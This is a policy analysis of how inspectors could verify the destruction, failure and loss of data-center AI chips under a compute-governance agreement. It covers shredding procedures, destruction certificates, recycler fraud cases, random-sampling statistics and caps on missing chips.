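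The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes broader guidance for American agencies and companies, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. In their July draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard wrote that the concern is the recorded data rather than the device. They advised against shredding or pulverizing storage devices that hold anything but the least sensitive data, because advanced laboratories might recover something from the pieces. A rule for AI chips can still accept shredding, because a fragment that holds a little data can't perform calculations.

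The draft distinguishes between verification, which is checking whether the machine did its job, and validation, which is checking whether the result is good enough. A shredder can work correctly and still leave pieces 50 percent larger than the owner allows. An examiner of AI chips should therefore sieve the residue even if the machine is on the NSA's list.

### What a certificate of destruction proves

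The certificate that Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend lists the device's maker, model and serial number, the method and tool used, and the name, signature and contact details of whoever checked the work, with the date and place. It is good evidence that a named person vouched for the destruction of a device with that serial number, but it does not prove that the number belonged to the device destroyed. Chandramouli and Hibbard also warn that if an organization loses track of devices before they reach the destruction stage, its certificates show only that it dealt with the ones that arrived.

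*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that would close this gap by tracking each chip from fabrication to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium. A destruction certificate would be the last entry in a chip's record, and any chip without one would still be counted as existing.

Certificates of destruction are also useless if nobody reads them. In 2016, the bank Morgan Stanley hired a moving company to clear out two data centers (Paben 2022, *Morgan Stanley pays millions more in wake of ITAD mishaps*). The movers switched to a recycler that the bank had not approved, and sold it drives containing customer data. They emailed the bank "certificates of indemnification", which recorded only that the recycler had taken possession of the devices and accepted the risk of losing them. The movers called these certificates of destruction,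 and nobody at the bank checked. The bank found out in October 2017, when a man in Oklahoma wrote that he had bought some of its drives online and could read them. Most of the roughly 1,000 drives were still missing when the SEC (2022), the American financial regulator, announced a $35 million penalty.

For AI chips, the witness rather than the owner should send the certificate to the register. The register should reject any certificate that lacks a serial number, a seal number or a weight.

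### The order of work at the site

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties (2023)* proposes that states keep data-center AI chips only at declared factories, data centers, storage sites and "elimination facilities", or briefly in transit between them. A GPU covered by the rule would violate it by being in an ordinary scrapyard, whether or not the GPU worked. Broken chips would therefore be shredded at an elimination facility.

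1. The examiner checks the seal on each container and confirms the GPU's identity.
2. A technician removes the cooler and the board. The examiner photographs the bare package on both sides and weighs it.
3. The examiner looks inside the machine and its collection bin to make sure that both are empty.
4. The technician feeds in the packages one at a time, in full view.
5. The examiner weighs and sieves the residue and keeps a sealed sample of each batch.
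6. The examiner and the owner's representative sign the report, and the register closes the serial numbers.

Weighing helps reveal whether someone pocketed a package between steps two and four. If 60 packages weigh 6 kilograms, each weighs about 100 grams. If the residue is 20 grams lighter than the packages were, the difference is probably lost dust, but a difference of 100 grams may mean a package is missing. A cheat could make up the weight with scrap metal, so a laboratory should occasionally test a sample of the residue for the expected share of silicon.

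Under NSA's manual, staff remove labels before destruction and mix the debris afterward, so that nobody can tell what a fragment came from. An examiner, however, needs to know what the debris came from. Staff can serve both purposes by removing the labels only after the examiner has recorded the GPU's identity, and mixing the debris only after the examiner has weighed and sampled it.

If each GPU takes five minutes, one examiner could check 80 GPUs, a month's broken units from an owner of 100,000, in less than seven hours, or about one working day.

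### What happened when Iraq destroyed weapons first

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and to destroy them under international supervision. Iraq secretly destroyed many of them that summer and did not tell the inspectors until March 1992. A 1999 UN report listed this secret destruction among the Iraqi actions that most harmed the inspectors' work.

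The inspectors could not rely on the debris. According to UNSCOM, the UN commission that ran the inspections, Iraq had planted, moved and removed pieces of weapons at some of the sites. Britain's Iraq Inquiry records that the commission could not account for about 16,000 empty munitions and 550 filled with mustard agent, mainly because Iraq had destroyed weapons without supervision.

Excavation has sometimes helped inspectors check claims that weapons were destroyed. Iraq said that it had destroyed 157 bombs built to carry biological agents. By 2003, excavations had accounted for 128 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, which left 29 unaccounted for. Bombs could still be counted after 12 years in the ground, but a bag of two-millimeter grit might come from 60 registered GPUs or from 60 factory rejects, and no laboratory could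 recover the serial numbers from it.

The draft AI treaty forbids states to destroy AI chips without oversight, and Iraq's case supports that rule. Searches after the 2003 invasion found no active stockpiles, so Iraq had probably destroyed most of what it could not account for, but it could not prove this. If an owner shreds a GPU before the examiner has seen it, the GPU should stay on the count as an unexplained loss, even if the owner was only clearing out a storeroom. The owner can avoid this by waiting a few weeks for the examiner.

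### Witnesses, cameras and recyclers

Apple's dispute with a Canadian recycler shows that several safeguards can fail together. *The details on Apple's lawsuit against GEEP Canada* (Paben, 2020) reports that Apple recorded the serial numbers of about 576,000 phones, tablets and watches that it sent to GEEP for shredding between 2015 and 2017. Nearly 100,000 of the devices, about one in six, were resold, even though GEEP had a contract, cameras and weight records and issued certificates of destruction.

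Apple alleges that GEEP employees moved devices out of the cameras' view, falsified records to account for the missing weight, and shipped the devices out as "copper bearings". GEEP does not dispute the resale but blames three rogue employees. Apple found out because phones with the serial numbers of devices sent for destruction connected to mobile networks in China. It could not detect resold devices that used only Wi-Fi. A diverted GPU in a closed data center would be just as hard to find, so a rule for chips has to rely more on controls at the shredder.

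A human witness is the most flexible of these controls, because a person can ask to open a cupboard, look behind the machine or repeat a weighing. But witnesses have to travel, they get tired and they may take bribes, so an agreement between rival states should include a witness from each side.

Cameras in sealed housings are cheaper and can run all night. They should keep every GPU in view from when its container is opened until its residue is sealed. A GPU that goes out of view for even a minute should go through the identity check again.

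A bonded recycler deposits money that it forfeits if it breaks the rules. The bond has to be large enough that the expected loss from cheating exceeds the gain. If a recycler could sell 100 repairable GPUs for $10,000 each, and had a one in five chance of being caught, the bond would have to exceed $5 million to outweigh the $1 million gain. A bond would not stop a dishonest employee who has no share in the company, and GEEP says that is who was responsible in its case.

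For a national law, it is probably enough to use a recycler that has posted a bond and is monitored by sealed cameras and surprise visits. Two rival states should have people witness the destruction of every batch, at least in the first few years, because neither could easily collect a bond from a company that the other government protects.

### Data, repairs and fault analysis

NSA's one-hour rule should resolve most of the owners' fears about their data, because a GPU's stacked memory is a form of DRAM and the processor's fast memory is SRAM. Both will have lost their contents long before a sealed GPU reaches the examiner. The board may carry a small flash chip that stores the startup software without power, but the owner can keep the board. An owner that is still unsure can ask the manufacturer for a statement of volatility, which lists the memories that lose their data when the power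 goes off.

Destruction conflicts more seriously with repair, because shredding a GPU that someone could fix wastes money and materials. Repair advocates made a similar complaint about Apple, arguing that its lawsuit showed it was destroying reusable devices. A write-off rule need not force owners to shred repairable GPUs, because they can still repair or sell a GPU that remains on the count. If technicians move a working package to a new board, the GPU's register entry should follow the package, because it contains the processor.

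Manufacturers also want some failed GPUs so that their engineers can cut them open and examine the faults under a microscope to learn why they failed. Banning this would make future chips less reliable. It would also remove a check on false reports, because a manufacturer that understands a fault can estimate how many GPUs it affects.

One answer is a holding store, a locked room at the manufacturer or the owner where failed GPUs could wait for analysis or spare parts. They would still be counted, for the same reason New START counted launchers held in reserve. Each GPU could stay for up to 12 months, after which the owner would have to repair it or destroy it in front of a witness. The store could hold up to 0.1 percent of the owner's GPUs, or 100 for an owner of 100,000.

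Fault analysis often destroys part of a die, so the laboratory should keep every piece and photograph the package before each cut. Before the pieces are shredded, the examiner can match them to the photographs. If a piece large enough to contain a working memory stack is missing, the GPU stays on the count until the laboratory finds the piece.

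## How many broken or missing chips a verifier can accept: worked numbers

A verifier has to decide how many of a large owner's reported failures are believable, how many broken chips to examine closely, and how many missing chips to accept.

In this example, an owner has 100,000 registered chips, and 5 percent of them fail permanently each year. That rate is an assumption and probably high, since operators replace about 1 percent of their GPUs a year or less, by their own counts. An honest owner would report about 5,000 broken chips a year and replace them. A dishonest owner would add 500 false reports. A report is false if the chip still works, or if the owner hands over a dead chip under the number of a chip it has sold or hidden.

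### Judging by the totals

Even if the true failure rate is exactly 5 percent, the number of failures varies by chance from year to year. If chips fail independently, the number follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √(100,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 69. An honest owner would report between about 4,860 and 5,140 failures in 95 years out of 100. A total of 5,500 is more than seven standard deviations above the average of 5,000 and would occur by chance less than once in a trillion years.

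The verifier has to decide how many reports should prompt it to ask questions. In its glossary of nuclear safeguards, the IAEA (2022) suggests keeping the probability of a false alarm small, for example 1 percent. For this owner, that gives a threshold of about 5,160 reports. A cheat who adds 275 false reports has a 95 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, but one who adds 100 will usually stay below it.

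Chips do not always fail independently. If every fault broke all eight chips in a server, the standard deviation would be about 195 chips, and an honest owner would have more than 5,500 broken chips about once in 200 years.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows the failure rate exactly. If it could be anywhere from 4 to 6 percent, an honest owner might report between 4,000 and 6,000 failures, so a total of 5,500 would not show whether any reports were false. A larger fleet does not help, because this uncertainty grows in proportion to the number of chips. To detect 500 false reports reliably, the verifier would have to know the rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point, which would take a year of confirmed records from about 47,500 chips of similar model, age and use.

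The problem remains at lower failure rates. Operators' counts suggest 450 to 1,000 failures a year, and that range is also wide enough to hide 500 false reports.

An owner who takes good care of its chips has the best opportunity to cheat. If its true rate is 4 percent and the verifier expects 5, it can file 1,000 false reports and still look average. Nuclear inspectors call this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). According to the IAEA, the diverter removes material and counts on measurement uncertainty to mask the loss. The IAEA's glossary also lists "MUF tuners", entries such as discards that can conceal a diversion if nobody verifies them. A chip written off without inspection could conceal a diversion in the same way.

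### Examining a random sample

Examining some of the chips avoids this problem, because the examiner does not need to know the true failure rate. Of the 5,500 chips that the dishonest owner hands over as broken, 5,000 really are broken, so a chip picked at random has a chance of about 0.909 of being broken. The chance that *n* picks are all broken is about 0.909ⁿ. This falls below 5 percent at 32 picks, so examining 32 chips gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false report.

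More generally, let *f* be the share of reports that are false and β the chance of missing them all that the verifier will accept. Then:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ ≤ β, so *n* ≥ ln β ÷ ln(1 − *f*)

With 50 false reports among 5,050, *f* is about 1 percent and the examiner needs to check about 300 chips. This number depends on the share of reports that are false and hardly at all on the total number of reports. If the owner had ten times as many chips and filed ten times as many false reports, 32 examinations would still be enough.

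The IAEA uses a slightly different formula, *n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*)), where *N* is the number of items and *D* the number of false ones. Each false item has an *n*/*N* chance of being in the sample, so the probability that the sample misses all *D* of them is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*. Setting this equal to β and solving for *n* gives the formula. The formula is approximate, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that the exact sample size is at most three items smaller in all cases relevant to safeguards. The table applies the IAEA formula to the example.

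| False reports, added to 5,000 honest ones | Examinations for a 50 percent chance of finding one | For 90 percent | For 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 | 26 | 33 |
| 50 | 70 | 228 | 294 |
| 5 | 648 | 1,848 | 2,256 |
| 1 | 2,501 | 4,501 | 4,751 |

A small random sample is likely to catch a large fraud but miss a tiny one. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) makes the same point about data audits. If auditors check each item with a probability of 10 percent, they have a better than 99 percent chance of selecting at least one bad item when there are 50, but only a 10 percent chance when there is one.

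The verifier therefore has to decide how many false reports matter before it can choose a sample size. Nuclear inspectors start from a significant quantity, roughly the amount of material needed for one bomb. Geist (2017), in *IAEA Sampling Plan*, describes a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, where a diverter would have to replace 15 with dummies to obtain a significant quantity of uranium-235. Inspectors who want a 50 percent chance of finding a dummy therefore measure five assemblies. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which need less work to be used in a bomb, they aim for a 90 percent chance. AI chips have no such obvious threshold, but a verifier can base one on the size of a training run.

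The sample size also depends on how soon the verifier wants to detect the fraud. Examining 32 chips a year means examining fewer than three a month. If the owner delivers its broken chips monthly, each delivery has the same share of false reports as the whole year's deliveries. A verifier that wants a 95 percent chance of catching the fraud within each delivery therefore has to examine about 32 chips a month, or 384 a year.

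The owner should submit its list of serial numbers before anyone draws the sample. If it then cannot produce a listed chip, that chip should count as a false report. Otherwise the owner could withdraw the chips it did not want examined.

If the examiner finds one false report among the 32 sampled, the total number of false reports could be anywhere from a handful to almost 900. The verifier should then take a second, larger sample, as nuclear inspectors do when they find a defect. If none of the 32 is false, the verifier can be fairly confident that there were fewer than 500 false reports. It cannot rule out 50, because a sample of 32 would have had only a 27 percent chance of including at least one of them.

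The same arithmetic applies to chips that the owner lists as working. If 500 of the 100,000 had been secretly removed, the verifier would have to check about 600 random chips for a 95 percent chance of detecting it. Avellar and Grunewald expect that asking owners to ship in random chips would add only a small fraction to the swaps that data centers already make. But at the replacement rate they cite, this owner swaps about 450 chips a year, so 600 requests would more than double the number of swaps. About 140 requests would give an even chance of detection, and inspectors could check the rest of the 600 during a visit.

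Shavit uses a similar formula to calculate how many working chips an inspector should check for traces of a forbidden training run. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, about 60 inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ calculations. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take about 24,300 inspections a year, because it would need so few of the chips.

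### When the examiner makes mistakes

The figures for broken chips assume that the examiner recognizes every false report in the sample. The examiner may miss one if a working chip fails to start because of a bad cable on the test bench, or if a dead stand-in carries convincing marks. If the examiner recognizes only a share *d* of false reports, the formula uses *d* × *f* in place of *f*.

| Share of false reports recognized | Sample to catch 500 | Sample to catch 50 |
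|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 32 | 302 |
| 75 percent | 43 | 402 |
| 50 percent | 65 | 604 |

The sample grows roughly in proportion to 1/*d*, but the number of inspections can rise faster when there are very few hidden sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates how many inspections are needed to find hidden groups of chips that are jointly training a model with 10²⁵ calculations. If each group has 16 chips, inspectors need 24,112 visits a year when every visit to a hidden group detects it, and exactly twice as many when only half do. For groups of 2,048 chips, the number rises from 329 to 1,525, more than four times as many. A run with groups that large probably has only one or two sites to find, so inspectors have to revisit places they have already checked.

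More examinations help only if the test's mistakes are random. If the owner has a forgery that the standard test never detects, *d* is zero for those chips and no sample is large enough. The verifier should therefore check some of the chips another way, such as by X-raying them or opening their packages.

Examiners can also call an honest report false, for example when a defective chip passes a brief test. Suppose the examiner wrongly flags 2 percent of honest reports. In a sample of 302 from an owner with 50 false reports, the examiner would flag about three false reports and six honest ones, so two thirds of the accusations would be wrong. With the same sample size, an owner with no false reports would almost certainly face at least one accusation.

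Examining flagged chips a second time reduces these errors. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a study of how to find nuclear weapons in orbit, relies on secondary inspection to remove false alarms. If two independent tests each flag 2 percent of honest reports, both will flag only one honest report in 2,500. Over 302 examinations, the honest owner's risk of a wrong accusation falls to about 11 percent, and a third such test cuts it to about 0.2 percent.

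Repeated tests also let some false reports through. If each test recognizes 90 percent of false reports and the verifier acts only when all three tests agree, it will act on 73 percent of the false reports it checks. To keep a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 50 false reports, it must enlarge the sample from about 300 to about 410. The extra testing seems worthwhile, since most owners will be honest most of the time.

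### Chips that nobody can produce

A verifier cannot use sampling to test a report that a chip fell off a ship, because there is no chip to examine. The verifier also cannot treat the missing chip as a measurement error. Measured totals never match exactly at nuclear plants that handle powders and liquids, but where inspectors count separate items, the IAEA expects the unaccounted-for amount to be zero and investigates any difference. Chips are also separate items, so a verifier that forgives missing chips is making a concession to honest owners.

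The CFE Treaty's negotiators faced the same difficulty with aircraft lost at sea. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, they did not require photographs of the destroyed item because there would often be none for such crashes. They also failed to agree on a right to inspect aircraft shot down as target drones, so they limited the number of aircraft that could be destroyed this way. A cap on missing chips would follow the same reasoning.

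The CFE cap on accidents, 1.5 percent of a state's ceiling, covered the whole 40-month reduction period, which averages about 0.45 percent a year. A cap of 1.5 percent a year for chips would allow more than three times that rate. The next table compares it with a cap of 0.1 percent a year.

The table also converts the missing chips, assumed to be H100s, into servers and into shares of two large training runs. The smaller run is based on Meta, which has trained models on about 100,000 chips at once. The larger is based on SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers, estimates that its computing power is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s from July 2026.

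| Cap and period | Missing chips | Eight-chip servers | Share of a 100,000-chip run | Share of a run using all of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent, one year | 100 | 12.5 | 0.1 percent | 0.01 percent |
| 0.1 percent, five years | 500 | 62.5 | 0.5 percent | 0.05 percent |
| 1.5 percent, one year | 1,500 | 187.5 | 1.5 percent | 0.14 percent |
| 1.5 percent, five years | 7,500 | 937.5 | 7.5 percent | 0.7 percent |

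The last column is only a rough guide. A data center can divide its chips among many jobs, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) points out, and training runs may outgrow today's sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run could use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s within two years.

A patient cheat can still make use of a small share of the chips. By Shavit's figures, which assume the chips run at full speed, 500 H100s could repeat the training of GPT-3 in about a week. The run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ calculations would take them eight years, but 7,500 H100s could finish it in about 200 days. The right cap therefore depends on which models the agreement is meant to prevent.

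This suggests a way to define a significant quantity of chips. If the agreement aims to prevent a secret run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ calculations within a year, the quantity is about 4,000 H100s. An owner that falsely reported losses up to an annual cap of 1.5 percent would pass that number in the third year. Under a cap of 0.1 percent, it would need 40 years, and the first chips would be obsolete by then.

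A percentage cap on each owner is weaker against a country that coordinates several owners. Ten owners of this size could together hide 1,000 chips a year under the 0.1 percent cap and pass a total of 4,000 in the fifth year. Shavit raises the same concern about a government that makes several companies contribute chips to one training run, and suggests monitoring all owners as if they were a single owner. An agreement between states should likewise add up each country's missing chips and carry the total forward from year to year.

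### One missing bomber and one missing chip

One bomber is the same share of START's 1,600 missiles and bombers as about 63 chips, or eight servers, are of 100,000 chips. But the bomber matters more, because it can carry many nuclear warheads and deliver them without other bombers. One chip cannot train a large AI model in any reasonable time, and even 63 would be of little use for training the largest ones.

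Even one missing bomber is therefore a military problem, while missing chips become a problem mainly as they accumulate, so a verifier can reasonably accept 100 missing chips a year without knowing what happened to each. It should look more closely at the pattern of losses. An owner that reports exactly 100 missing chips every year deserves more attention than one that loses 300 in a single documented shipwreck, because accidental losses rarely equal the allowance year after year.

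### What a cap does to an honest owner after a fire

A fire destroys 2,000 of the owner's 100,000 chips. Examiners find the remains of 1,400, which come off the count. The other 600 were probably in the part of the building that collapsed, but nobody can show it.

Under a cap of 1.5 percent, all 600 come off the count and the owner can replace them. Under a cap of 0.1 percent, only 100 come off and the other 500 still count, so the owner may run only 99,500 chips. At $20,000 per chip, the owner may not replace $10 million worth of chips that it lost through no fault of its own.

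The verifier could soften this by setting one cap of 500 chips for five years instead of 100 for each year. If the owner had no earlier losses, 500 of the 600 chips would come off the count at once and the other 100 would stay on it. A cheating owner could still hide at most 500 chips over the five years, but it could hide all of them in the first year.

The verifier could also allow fewer replacements, for example by letting the owner replace all of the first 100 missing chips and half of the rest. The table compares this rule with the simpler ones, first for the honest owner and then for a cheat who staged the loss and kept the 600 chips.

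| Rule for the 600 missing chips | Working chips an honest owner may have | Working chips a cheat would have |
|---|---|---|
| Replace all 600 | 100,000 | 100,600 |
| Replace 100 | 99,500 | 100,100 |
| Replace 100 and half of the rest | 99,750 | 100,350 |

In every row, the cheat ends up with 600 more chips than the honest owner. A rule on replacements can shift the harm from one side to the other, but only evidence about the 600 chips can reduce it. If examiners found another 300 dies in the rubble, the honest owner would recover most of its loss, and a cheat would have had to burn 300 real chips.

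Another option is to charge a fee for each missing chip above the cap. An owner that sells an H100 on China's black market for about $50,000 and buys a legal replacement for $20,000 makes about $30,000. A fee of at least $30,000 per chip would remove that profit, so the owner could be allowed to replace all the missing chips. At $30,000 per chip, the honest owner would pay $15 million for its 500 chips, but it could insure against that loss.

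The fee would probably deter companies that cheat for money. It would do little to stop a government that wants the chips for a secret project, since $15 million is a small part of what a large data center costs. Between rival states, a lower allowance for replacements is the better choice, because a state cannot pay to exceed it.
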